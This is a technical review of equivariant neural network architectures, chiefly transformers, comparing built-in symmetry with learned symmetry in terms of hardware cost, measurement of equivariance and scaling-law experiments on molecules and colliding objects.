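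To apply its nonlinear function, EquiformerV2 treats a feature as a signal on a sphere, samples it at grid points, transforms each sample and converts the result back. This step is only approximately equivariant because a general nonlinear function creates detail too fine for any fixed grid. *EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) replaces that function with one that multiplies signals on the sphere. Multiplication at most doubles the signals' highest degree, so a moderate grid can record the result exactly.

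### Geometric algebra

*Geometric Algebra Transformer* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2023) describes GATr, a transformer that stores geometric objects in its tokens. Each channel of a token holds 16 numbers, which together form a multivector. Different slots represent scalars, planes, lines and points. For instance, a point with coordinates (x, y, z) fills four slots with x, y, z and 1. Rotations, reflections and translations act on the 16 numbers as matrices, so a token can hold an absolute position. Networks based on irreps usually work with differences between positions instead.

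An unconstrained linear map between two multivectors has 256 weights, but Brehmer and colleagues proved that an equivariant one has only nine. Five of these rescale the different kinds of object, and four allow a limited transfer between kinds. Equivariant linear maps are too restrictive on their own, so GATr adds two fixed ways of multiplying multivectors, the geometric product and the join. Without an operation like the join, the network couldn't compute the distance between two points.

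For attention, GATr takes the dot product of a query and a key over eight of the 16 numbers. Translations leave these eight unchanged, and rotations and reflections multiply them by an orthogonal matrix, so the score is invariant. A point's coordinates are among the other eight numbers, however, so this score alone contains no information about distance. The designers therefore appended extra entries to the queries and keys. For two points a and b, a dot product of five numbers is enough to give the negative squared distance:

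(2a, −|a|², 1)·(b, 1, −|b|²) = 2a·b − |a|² − |b|² = −|a − b|²

GATr can run on the same optimised attention software as other transformers because the whole score is still an ordinary dot product. This software never stores the full table of scores, so its memory use grows linearly with the number of tokens rather than quadratically.

GATr's extra computation comes from its multivector layers. It is slower than a standard transformer with few tokens, but with thousands of tokens attention takes up most of the time and the two run at about the same speed. In a test on synthetic data, GATr handled tens of thousands of tokens, while the SE(3)-Transformer and another equivariant network ran out of memory with about a hundredth as many. The test required every item to interact with every other, which puts designs that normally connect only near neighbours at a disadvantage. Brehmer and colleagues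 also caution that no settings make such different architectures fully comparable.

### Finite groups and shared weights

A finite group allows a simpler construction. *Quick ViTs* adapts the vision transformer to the eight transformations that map a square onto itself: four rotations (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) and four reflections. The numbers in each token come in sets of eight, one for each transformation, like the filter copies of Cohen and Welling. Rotating the image moves the patches and reorders the eight numbers in each set.

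An unconstrained layer that maps eight numbers to eight has 64 weights. Requiring it to commute with the reorderings leaves eight free weights, just as it left four for the four-pixel ring. But the matrix still has 64 entries, so applying it still takes 64 multiplications.

Nordström and colleagues change coordinates to save arithmetic as well. A fixed matrix, the group's Fourier transform, splits the eight numbers into irreps. Four of these are one-dimensional, and a fifth is two-dimensional and appears twice, which accounts for all eight numbers (4 + 2·2). By Schur's lemma, a basic theorem about irreps, an equivariant linear map cannot mix different irreps, and between two copies of the same irrep (for a group like this one) it can only multiply by a number. In the ring example, the convolution likewise multiplied the signal's sum by 3 and its alternating sum by 1 without mixing them.

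Each one-dimensional irrep therefore needs one weight and one multiplication. The two copies of the two-dimensional irrep need four weights, because each output copy can depend on both input copies. Each of those weights multiplies two components, which makes eight multiplications.

| Part of the layer | Numbers stored | Free weights | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four one-dimensional irreps | 4 | 4 | 4 |
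| Two copies of the two-dimensional irrep | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Equivariant layer in total | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Unconstrained layer | 8 | 64 | 64 |

The equivariant layer needs 64/12, or 5.33, times fewer FLOPs and has 64/8, or 8, times fewer parameters. These ratios hold at any width. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and outputs, the multiplications per token fall from 1,048,576 to 196,608 and the weights from 1,048,576 to 131,072. The saving for a whole network is a little smaller because the attention scores take as many FLOPs as before. The usual nonlinear functions, which act on each number separately, are equivariant only in the original coordinates, where the group just reorders the numbers. The network therefore has to convert its features to those coordinates before each of these functions and back again afterwards.

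*Platonic Transformers* (Islam, Anand and colleagues, 2025) extends weight sharing to points in three dimensions. It uses the rotations that map a Platonic solid onto itself (12 for a tetrahedron, 24 for an octahedron and 60 for an icosahedron). Each rotation defines a reference frame, and each token holds one set of features per frame. Each frame has its own attention heads, which use positions measured in that frame. Rotary position embedding, a standard technique, makes the attention scores depend on relative rather than absolute positions.

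Rotating the input by a member of the group makes each head compute what another head computed before the rotation. The set of scores across all heads stays the same, but, unlike in Quick ViTs, a given head's scores can change, so the network can attend differently in different directions. When Islam and colleagues summed the scores over the frames to make them invariant, the error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment rose from 0.01 to 0.02.

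A Platonic Transformer normally keeps its weights in the original coordinates, so it does the same arithmetic as a standard transformer of equal width with fewer independent parameters. On one batch of molecules, a training step took 67 milliseconds without rotational symmetry, 65 with the tetrahedral group, 70 with the octahedral and 77 with the icosahedral. The Fourier method can also be used here, and for the tetrahedral group it cuts the multiplications in a linear layer by a factor of up to 4.5, or 4 in the version Islam and colleagues implemented.

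The guarantee covers only the chosen group. Under arbitrary rotations, the predictions of an untrained octahedral model varied by about 2.8%, against 21% for the version without rotational symmetry. After training on randomly rotated molecules, the figures fell to 0.43% and 0.66%. Training removed most of the variation in both models and made the one without rotational symmetry almost as consistent as the octahedral one.

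### A reference frame for each token

The methods above all constrain the layers inside the network. *Lorentz Local Canonicalization*, or LLoCa (Spinner, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), instead changes the coordinates in which the network receives its data. It was designed for particle physics, where the relevant symmetry group is the Lorentz group of special relativity. This group contains rotations and boosts, which are changes to the viewpoint of a moving observer. Each token is a particle with an energy and three components of momentum, which together form a four-vector x.

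A small equivariant network first predicts three four-vectors for each particle, as weighted sums of the particles' momenta. A fixed procedure turns them into four perpendicular axes of unit length, which make up a 4×4 matrix L, the particle's own reference frame. *Lorentz-Equivariance without Limitations* (2025), a follow-up written for physicists, explains that L is itself a Lorentz transformation. If a Lorentz transformation Λ acts on the whole event, x becomes Λx and L becomes LΛ⁻¹. The coordinates of the particle in its own frame do not change:

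(LΛ⁻¹)(Λx) = Lx

Any network can process these local coordinates without breaking the symmetry, and multiplying its outputs by L⁻¹ gives equivariant results. LLoCa reduces to an ordinary network if every frame is the identity, and to data augmentation if all particles share one random frame. Researchers can therefore compare the three approaches using the same code.

Attention between particles takes more care because each particle describes its query and key in its own frame. Particle i has to convert the key of particle j with the matrix LᵢLⱼ⁻¹, which would mean a separate conversion for every pair. LLoCa avoids this by measuring similarity with the Minkowski product, the product of the time components minus the products of the space components. Lorentz transformations preserve it, so:

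⟨qᵢ, LᵢLⱼ⁻¹kⱼ⟩ = ⟨Lᵢ⁻¹qᵢ, Lⱼ⁻¹kⱼ⟩

The network now has to convert each token into a common frame only once. Flipping the sign of three components turns the Minkowski product into an ordinary dot product, which standard attention software can compute.

Converting features between frames greatly affects accuracy. Spinner and colleagues trained transformers to predict the probability of a particle collision. When the tokens exchanged only plain numbers, which need no conversion, the error was 54 millionths, compared with 11.9 for a transformer with no built-in Lorentz symmetry. Adding vectors to the messages reduced the error to 1.5. Using a single learned frame for all particles gave an error of 5.9.

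The extra computation comes from predicting the frames and doing the conversions. Spinner and colleagues put the overhead at 10–30% more FLOPs and 30–110% more training time, although their figures for one classification task show a 43% increase in FLOPs for the plain transformer. The frames also can't be constructed if the predicted vectors are parallel, but the researchers found that this did not happen in practice with three or more particles.

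### The hardware objection

In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, an essay on molecular modelling, Chaitanya Joshi uses the phrase "hardware lottery" to describe how the fit between architectures and chips determines which ideas succeed. Graphics processors (GPUs) handle the dense multiplications of a standard transformer more efficiently than the sparse messages that many molecular networks pass between neighbouring atoms, and high-degree irreps require additional memory and arithmetic. Joshi estimates that training an equivariant network of this kind takes orders of magnitude longer than training a standard transformer.

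One measurement by Islam and colleagues is consistent with this. On a batch of 64 molecules, one layer of an early irreps network, the Tensor Field Network, took about 590 milliseconds, while a standard transformer layer took 2.0 milliseconds and a Platonic Transformer layer took 2.8. The Tensor Field Network predates the tensor product that needs less computation, so its time overstates how long current designs take. The objection also applies much less to methods that keep the dense multiplications of a standard transformer.

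Joshi still favours equivariance for interatomic potentials, but expects researchers to move away from it in generative models of molecules. Erik Bekkers, one of the designers of the Platonic Transformer, replied that equivariant generative models scale better than unconstrained ones with the same number of parameters. Joshi answered that it would be more practical to compare models by FLOPs or running time.

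Reducing FLOPs may not save much time, partly because of arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Below a certain intensity, the chip spends part of its time waiting for data, so reducing the arithmetic further saves little time. For Nvidia's A100 GPU, this threshold is 156 operations per byte with 16-bit numbers and 10 with 32-bit numbers, because the chip calculates 16 times faster with 16-bit numbers.

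Consider a layer that takes B tokens from width C to width F and stores each number in P bytes. A standard layer performs 2BCF operations and moves P(BC + CF + BF) bytes, for the inputs, the weights and the outputs. The equivariant layer of Quick ViTs divides the operations by 5.33, but in the bytes it divides only the weight term, CF, by 8. With 12,544 tokens and widths of 1,024 and 4,096, the weights account for just 6% of the data. The chip therefore moves almost as many bytes as before for less than a fifth of the arithmetic, and the intensity falls from about 770 to 150, just below the threshold. Nordström and colleagues measured the resulting speed-ups:

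| Precision | Width in and out | Intensity, standard | Intensity, equivariant | Threshold | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,024 to 4,096 | 770 | 150 | 156 | 2.6× |
| 16-bit | 8,192 to 32,768 | 4,300 | 1,200 | 156 | 4.6× |
| 32-bit | 1,024 to 4,096 | 380 | 80 | 10 | 4.8× |
| 32-bit | 8,192 to 32,768 | 2,200 | 580 | 10 | 5.33× |

The speed-up gets closer to the theoretical 5.33 as layers get wider, so this design suits large models better than small ones. The Fourier version of the Platonic Transformer shows the same trend. At a width of 576, it was slightly slower than the normal version, taking 19 seconds per pass through the data instead of 18. At a width of 2,016, it took 45 seconds instead of 63, so a fourfold reduction in the linear layers' arithmetic still made training only 1.4 times faster.

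*Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (Favaro, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker example in L-GATr, a version of GATr for the Lorentz group. Most entries in the matrices of its linear layers are zero. Skipping the zeros cut the whole network's operations from about 2.0 billion to 350 million per input, but training on a GPU took 63 hours with the zeros skipped and 57 hours with them included. On a CPU, skipping them was faster.

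Building in a symmetry can also make a transformer harder to train at low precision. Standard transformers commonly train with 16-bit numbers for most operations, and the plain transformer in this study lost no accuracy by doing so. L-GATr, its slimmer variant and the LLoCa transformer lost so much accuracy that Favaro and colleagues kept them at 32 bits, giving up the speed-up available to the plain transformer. Quick ViTs do train with 16-bit numbers, probably because their symmetry only reorders numbers and flips signs, which causes no rounding error, whereas a boost multiplies components by numbers that can be large.

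### Faster software

Defenders of equivariant networks reply that much of the slowness comes from immature software. Specialists have spent years optimising the code that runs standard transformers, while a new equivariant layer often starts as a chain of general-purpose commands. Each command launches a kernel, a small GPU program that reads its data from memory and writes the result back. Fusing several kernels into one avoids the intermediate reads and writes. Nordström and colleagues, for example, wrote one kernel that converts features out of the Fourier coordinates, applies the nonlinear function and converts them back.

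Liao and colleagues made EquiformerV3 train 1.75 times faster than EquiformerV2 at the same accuracy. The older code rotated the features with a matrix D, then rearranged them with a permutation matrix S, and repeated the rearrangement in every planar layer. Since S(Dx) = (SD)x, the new code computes SD once and skips the separate rearrangements. They also made the network compatible with PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. To do this, they had to compute constant matrices in advance and state the sizes of some outputs explicitly.

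Two libraries, Nvidia's cuEquivariance and the open-source OpenEquivariance, provide custom kernels for equivariant operations. EquiformerV3's speed-up does not depend on such kernels, and Liao and colleagues suggest writing similar ones for the rotated tensor product as future work.

Better software also speeds up standard transformers, so it narrows the gap by less than the equivariant models' speed-ups suggest. With compilation and other improvements, Favaro and colleagues cut L-GATr's training time on one task from 166 hours to 57, but the plain transformer's time also fell, from 15 hours to 9. L-GATr went from taking eleven times as long as the plain transformer to about six times as long. The LLoCa transformer, which keeps most of the standard architecture, took 12 hours.

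## Learning the symmetry with an ordinary transformer

Designers who leave the transformer's layers unchanged can keep using the fast, mature software built for them. The symmetry then has to come from training, which makes it approximate, or from a procedure wrapped around the network, which can make it exact.

| Method | What it changes | Symmetry | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Training examples | Approximate | Longer training |
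| Symmetry loss | Training objective | Approximate | Extra passes during training |
| Group averaging | Predictions, averaged over the group | Exact for finite groups | One pass per transformation |
| Canonicalisation | Pose of each input | Exact if the pose is well defined | Finding the pose |
| Frame averaging | Predictions, averaged over a few poses | Exact | One pass per pose |

### Wrapping an ordinary network

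Group averaging, the operation in Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem, needs one pass through the network for each transformation, so averaging over the rotations of a cube takes 24 passes. A continuous group has infinitely many transformations, so a finite average only approximates the symmetry, as *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) points out.

Canonicalisation needs only one pass, on the standard pose, and then turns the output back. If c(x) is the transformation that carries the standard pose to x, the prediction is

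F(x) = c(x)·f(c(x)⁻¹·x)

Here f can be any ordinary network. According to *CP²* (2025), F is equivariant if c is, meaning c(g·x) = g·c(x). The network then receives the same input whichever way the object faces, because c(g·x)⁻¹·g·x = c(x)⁻¹·g⁻¹·g·x = c(x)⁻¹·x. On the four-pixel ring, one such rule shifts the signal until its largest pixel comes first. All four shifts of (5, 1, 0, 2) then reach the network as (5, 1, 0, 2).

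Some inputs have no unique standard pose. For example, two pixels tie for the largest in (5, 1, 5, 2). Frame averaging handles such inputs by running the network on a small set of poses, called a frame, and averaging the results. Transforming the input by h must transform every member of the frame by h (*Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, 2026). Because the average is finite, the method also works for non-compact groups such as translations, where no uniform average over the whole group exists.

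These methods can also make a model symmetric after training. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, used canonicalisation for this and found that the chosen poses could differ from those in the model's training data. For example, a canonicaliser that turned every photograph on its side would be consistent, but the model would perform badly because it had learned from upright photographs. They restored performance by training the canonicaliser to prefer the poses common in the original training data.

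Finding the pose can take a lot of compute. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) uses a small network to score every orientation of the input, so the large pretrained network runs only once. The small network needs no equivariant layers.

### Why a standard pose can make predictions jump

Suppose the network that follows the ring rule returns the second pixel it receives. For (5, 1, 4.99, 2), it returns 1. If the third pixel rises to 5.01, the standard pose becomes (5.01, 2, 5, 1) and the output jumps to 2. Frame averaging gives 1.5 at the tie, but the output is still 1 just below it and 2 just above it. Such a jump would be a serious fault in an interatomic potential, because the force is the slope of the energy, and the slope is undefined at a jump.

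Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no continuous canonicalisation exists for rotations of three or more points in space, or for reorderings of two or more points in two or more dimensions. One does exist for translations, since subtracting the first point's position from all the others is continuous.

In the simplest example, two real numbers are equivalent if they differ by an integer. A canonicalisation must send each number x to x + k(x), where k(x) is an integer. If the rule is continuous, k(x) must be constant, because an integer can change only by jumping. But then 0 goes to k and 1 goes to k + 1, although they are equivalent and should go to the same number. The proof for rotations needs more advanced topology.

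Larger frames don't solve the problem efficiently. For rotations in the plane, Dym and colleagues proved that no finite frame preserves continuity, and for reorderings only the full set does. They instead use a weighted average in which a pose's weight falls smoothly to zero before the pose drops out. In the ring example, the weight would shift gradually from one pose to the other as the third pixel overtook the first, so the output would change gradually from 1 to 2. For n points in three-dimensional space, their construction uses up to n(n − 1) poses, or 380 for 20 atoms. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) cites the large number of transformations as a drawback of such weighted frames.

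### What augmentation already penalises

*Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (Nowara, Rackers and colleagues, 2025) splits the squared error on randomly rotated examples into the error of the orbit average and the variance of the predictions around it, much as Elesedy and Zaidi did. Data augmentation therefore implicitly penalises inconsistency between orientations as well as inaccuracy.

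An explicit symmetry loss lets the designer penalize inconsistency more heavily, but neither this loss nor augmentation removes it completely. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) tested VMamba, an image classifier that is not a transformer. After training with rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction, VMamba's accuracy still varied between 85.0% and 86.5% across the four quarter turns. Augmentation also lowered its accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%. A version with built-in rotation symmetry stayed between 88.44% and 88.58%.

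### Which symmetries a small transformer learns

Some symmetries are much easier to learn from augmented data than others. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a standard transformer to classify point clouds, with one token per point and no positional encodings. The model had two blocks with one attention head each, and about 51,000 parameters. They varied the symmetry group and the number of transformed copies of each training example, then measured accuracy and how much the predicted class probabilities changed when they transformed the input.

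They built one dataset, 3D Topology, from five shapes: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. Stretching or shearing a shape does not change its class, so the labels are invariant under every group in the study. The other dataset, ModelNet10, contains objects from ten categories, with each object represented by 1,024 points.

On 3D Topology, the transformer needed only a few copies to learn translations, rotations, reflections and changes of scale, separately or in combination. It needed many more to learn general linear maps, which also stretch and shear, and even then its accuracy was lower and its predictions were less consistent. On ModelNet10, it again needed few copies for translation and scale, but it needed more for rotation, and combining rotation with translation was harder than learning either one alone.

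A model that is exactly invariant to a translation t and a rotation R is also invariant to their combination, since f(t(Rx)) = f(Rx) = f(x). Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that the combination is hard to learn because data are limited. Rotations and translations have three degrees of freedom each but six together, so the same number of copies covers the combined group more thinly. The same attention layers must also handle both symmetries, and small inconsistencies can add up. Adding attention heads did not help much, and the heads did not clearly specialise in different symmetries.

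They also tested whether the learned invariance extends to larger transformations than those in training.

| Transformation | Range in training | Range in the extrapolation test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Translation | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Scaling | ×1 to ×1.5 | ×1.5 to ×2 |

The transformer stayed approximately invariant in the new ranges. It was far more accurate than DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately and adds up the results. It came close to PointNet on rotations, even though PointNet has dedicated sub-networks that can learn to canonicalise the input. Translation was the hardest symmetry to extrapolate, although it was among the easiest to learn within the training range. The translation test was also modest, since the objects' coordinates run from −1 to 1. A network that uses only differences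 between positions would handle a shift of 100 equally well, but the experiment gives no evidence that the trained transformer would.

### How attention comes to ignore orientation

Up to a constant factor, the attention score of two tokens xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where the matrix B combines the learned query and key weights. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is a multiple of the tokens' inner product, so applying the same rotation or reflection to both tokens leaves it unchanged. If B is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the score of the point (1, 0) with itself is 2, and a quarter turn changes it to 1.

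Training doesn't have to make B an exact multiple of the identity. Softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row of scores, so only the differences within each row matter. Santos-Escriche and colleagues proved that a rotation R leaves the attention weights unchanged exactly when, for all tokens i, j and k,

xᵢᵀ(RBRᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0

The condition has to hold only for the data and rotations the model is given. In a transformer trained on ModelNet10 with 16 rotated copies per example, the attention weights for unseen objects barely changed under rotation. The mechanism may also explain the trouble with general linear maps, because stretching and shearing change inner products.

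The trained transformer handled translations differently. Each point in an object attended mostly to a single landmark point, and the attention output pointed roughly opposite to the token it was added to. In effect, the block subtracted the landmark's position, leaving relative coordinates. This subtraction relies on the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. When the researchers removed these connections, the model could no longer be both accurate and invariant. Scale invariance came largely from layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size.

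The attention weights were also nearly invariant when the model predicted the direction perpendicular to a surface at each point, an output that must rotate with the input. Exact equivariance would require the matrix that produces the values to be a multiple of the identity. It was not, but the values still behaved almost equivariantly on the test data. Santos-Escriche and colleagues have not yet intervened on these mechanisms to confirm that they cause the invariance. They also studied only small models, so a large transformer may solve the problem differently.

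### A symmetry loss for interatomic potentials

Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, applied a symmetry loss inside the network. Their method, TransIP, trains a standard transformer f to turn a molecule m into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. No one knows in advance how these numbers should change when the molecule rotates, so a small second network T learns to predict the change. The loss is

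‖f(g·m) − T(g, f(m))‖²

for a random rotation g. Training adds this term to the usual errors in energy and force. Elhag and colleagues compared TransIP with the same transformer trained by augmentation, using OMol25, a large dataset of quantum-chemical calculations. With one million molecules and 14 million parameters, the average force error was 255 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström) for TransIP and 600 for augmentation. The following results are for four million molecules, after five passes through the data.

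| Parameters | Force error, augmentation (meV/Å) | Force error, TransIP (meV/Å) | Energy error, augmentation (meV/atom) | Energy error, TransIP (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 180.3 | 146.6 | 23.5 | 22.3 |
| 85 million | 367.8 | 73.9 | 100.1 | 12.7 |
| 302 million | 485.2 | 57.8 | 120.1 | 10.5 |

The paper's abstract reports a 40% to 60% improvement over augmentation across dataset sizes, but for the small model with four million molecules, the improvement was only 19% for forces and 5% for energies. The gap was much bigger for the larger models, but the augmented models got worse as they grew, which looks more like a failure of optimisation than a limit of augmentation. Elhag and colleagues also tuned the weight of TransIP's extra loss on validation data. TransIP has to embed each molecule twice, so equal numbers of training examples do not mean equal computation.

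After 80 passes over the training data, the largest TransIP model had an energy error of 1.60 meV per atom and a force error of 14.7 meV/Å. A small version of eSEN, an equivariant network for interatomic potentials, had errors of 1.89 and 11.1. This version computes forces from the energy, as TransIP does. TransIP processed about 25,000 atoms per second and eSEN about 15,000. In these longer runs, TransIP also received the distances between atoms as input features. Distances are invariant to rotation, so part of the symmetry was built in rather than learned. In a separate short test, adding distances roughly halved the small TransIP model's force error, from 82.3 to 41.5 meV/Å.

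Across three TransIP models trained on one, two and four million molecules, accuracy improved as the embeddings became more equivariant. Elhag and colleagues take this as evidence that learned equivariance helps, but more data could have improved accuracy and equivariance independently.

### Built-in symmetry and augmentation on the same network

Local canonicalisation allows a closer comparison because, as with LLoCa, giving every token the same random frame turns the equivariant network into an ordinary one with augmentation. Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, made this comparison with an attention-based network on QM9, a dataset of small molecules. They kept the architecture and training settings the same, varied the amount of training data, and predicted the size of the dipole moment and the energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital.

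For both properties, the equivariant version's error fell faster as the data grew, but with little data the augmented version sometimes had the lower error. The linear regression example would suggest the opposite, since there the constraint helps most when data is scarce. Gerhartz and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but they note that earlier work found it with a different architecture and dataset. The equivariant version may need more data because it must also learn to predict useful frames. Random rotations may also reduce overfitting in the augmented version. The training settings, which both versions shared, could also suit one better.

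Generative models apply a network many times, so small inconsistencies can accumulate. Nowara and colleagues studied VoxMol, a mainly convolutional network with 111 million parameters that represents a molecule as densities on a three-dimensional grid. It learns to remove noise from molecules, then generates new ones by altering and denoising a seed molecule. With augmentation, it learned to denoise consistently from as little as 1% of the 1.1 million training molecules. However, the test of consistency was lenient. The output only had to change by less than the ordinary reconstruction error when the input was rotated, and a model trained without augmentation also passed.

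Generation was harder. When the researchers rotated the seed, the share of VoxMol's generated molecules that were chemically stable fell from 72% to 71% with augmentation and the full dataset, from 75% to 70% with half the data, and from 66% to 61% without augmentation. They tested only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, so the results do not cover the angles in between.

An equivariant version gave 41% in both cases. It had only 0.5 million parameters because a larger one would have taken too long to train. This is good evidence that this equivariant design is slow to train, but it doesn't show whether molecule generation benefits from built-in symmetry. The equivariant model's molecules were also more varied, with 95% unique compared with 57% for VoxMol.

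### How researchers measure learned symmetry

The most direct way to measure equivariance is to transform an input and compare f(g·x) with g·f(x). The result depends on which transformations the researcher samples. For example, testing only whole-pixel shifts misses errors from aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid appears as a false coarser pattern. When the image moves by half a pixel, the false pattern moves by the wrong amount.

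Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, used infinitesimal transformations to avoid choosing a step size. They rotate the input by an angle t, rotate the output back by t, and take the derivative with respect to t at zero. An equivariant network's result doesn't depend on t, so the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error is the average squared size of this derivative, divided by the number of outputs. They can also use the chain rule to calculate how much each layer contributes.

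Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 image classifiers. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than vision transformers, despite their built-in bias, partly because both kinds contain layers that cause aliasing. Larger models and better training reduced the equivariance error more than an architectural change designed to limit aliasing. They also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on rotated handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.14% of them, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's network and 0.68% for the best equivariant network in the comparison.

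A small local error does not guarantee consistency under large transformations. A classifier might give the same answer when a 6 tilts by one degree and still call it a 9 when it is upside down. If the local error were zero for every possible input, the network would be equivariant to all rotations, but researchers measure it only on the images in a dataset. Learned equivariance depends on the data. The error was larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images unlike those in training. These differences were similar for convolutional networks and vision transformers.

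These measures don't show what happens to geometric information inside the network. Nowara and colleagues found that rotating a molecule greatly changed VoxMol's internal embedding, and concluded that the network had learned redundant representations of the same molecule. But comparing raw embeddings tests only for invariance, and an equivariant embedding should change when the input rotates. TransIP's embeddings also changed, but Elhag and colleagues found that, for a given rotation, a single orthogonal matrix shared by all the molecules they tested accounted for most of the change.

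*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures equivariance and invariance separately. It records one layer's activations for a set of images and for transformed copies, then finds weighted combinations of image positions that correlate as strongly as possible between the originals and the copies. The equivariance score is the average correlation, which is high if a linear map can recover the original information, even from different positions. The invariance score also requires the two sets of weights to match, so it is high only if the information also stays in the same positions.

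In the deepest layers of a convolutional network, augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41. A vision transformer's invariance score stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 at every depth. The analysis left out the class token, which such models commonly use to make their final prediction, so these low scores don't show that the model's classifications were unstable. Lin and colleagues note that their scores can miss nonlinear relationships. The scores also allow any linear map between the two sets of activations, without testing whether the maps for successive rotations combine as the rotations do.

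## Controlled scaling experiments

Comparing two trained models gives only one point on each scaling curve, so it can't show whether an advantage will last at larger scales. To find out, researchers have to train each architecture at many sizes and compute budgets, fit a scaling law to the runs, and compare the prefactors and exponents. Two detailed studies have done this for geometric symmetry, and the equivariant model's advantage stayed roughly constant for colliding objects but grew with compute for molecules.

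### Can architecture change the exponent?

Background evidence comes from language modelling. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures on the same web text, with sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The architectures improved with scale at very different rates. The ordinary transformer improved fastest, although other designs often did better at a given amount of compute. The loss of Performer, which approximates attention to save computation on long texts, fell by only 2.7% between the "base" and "large" sizes, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, did well on language tasks at the smallest sizes but fell behind at larger ones.

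Sutton would predict this pattern, but it provides little evidence about symmetry because none of the ten designs builds in a geometric symmetry. Tay and colleagues also trained every model for the same number of steps, so the slopes partly reflect how well that schedule suited each design.

Researchers still disagree about whether architecture can change the scaling exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms, such as the strong nonlinearity of softmax and the averaging effect of many layers, fix the exponents of current language models. They argue that data and architectural details change only the coefficients. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports better exponents from two changes to a language model: a small added component called a boundary operator, and a procedure that doubles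 the passes through the network's core partway through training. If these fits hold up, they are a counterexample to Liu and Gore's claim. The proposed explanation for the boundary operator's effect is that it helps deeper models more, and compute-optimal models get deeper as compute grows. By the same reasoning, a built-in symmetry would improve the exponent only if its benefit grew with scale.

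### A constant advantage on colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues wanted a task with an exact symmetry, unlimited, easily generated data and plenty of room for improvement. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Each object's surface is a mesh of triangles, and a scene has 5,470 of them on average. Given the mesh at two moments, a model predicts where every corner will be at the next. The loss is the mean squared error of those positions. Collisions make the task hard because they change velocities almost instantly and rarely happen exactly at a corner.

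The two competitors were a standard transformer and GATr, the equivariant transformer based on geometric algebra. Both use one token per triangle, and both received the same two pieces of help. Half of the attention heads could look only at triangles of the same object, and each model averaged its predicted motion over an object so that the object stayed rigid. The researchers varied the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ nominal FLOPs, and tried several combinations of model size and training length at each budget. The best achievable losses followed these laws:

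- Standard transformer: loss = 1.03 / C^0.268
- Equivariant transformer: loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

The 95% interval for the equivariant model's exponent, 0.212 to 0.267, lies almost entirely within the standard model's, 0.213 to 0.284. The size of the equivariant model's advantage has to be measured within the tested range of compute budgets. The ratio of the prefactors, about 7, applies only at a budget of one FLOP, because the ratio of predicted losses changes with compute when the exponents differ.

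At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, for example, the equivariant law gives a loss of 0.14 / 10^(18 × 0.236), or 7.9 × 10⁻⁶. The standard transformer reaches the same loss when 1.03 / C^0.268 = 7.9 × 10⁻⁶. Solving for C gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, which is 12 times the compute. The same calculation at the other budgets gives:

| Budget (nominal FLOPs) | Standard loss (× 10⁻⁵) | Equivariant loss (× 10⁻⁵) | Ratio of losses | Extra compute the standard model needs |
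|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 21× |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 16× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.0 | 12× |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.83 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 9× |

Because the loss is a squared error, halving it reduces the typical error in position by only about 30%. The saving in compute looks much larger because the exponents are small.

In the central fits, the equivariant model's advantage shrinks slowly as compute grows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the general rule that the ratio of the standard loss to the equivariant loss changes as C raised to the difference between the exponents, here 0.236 − 0.268 = −0.032. If both lines continued unchanged, they would cross near 10²⁷ FLOPs, and the standard transformer would have the lower loss beyond that point.

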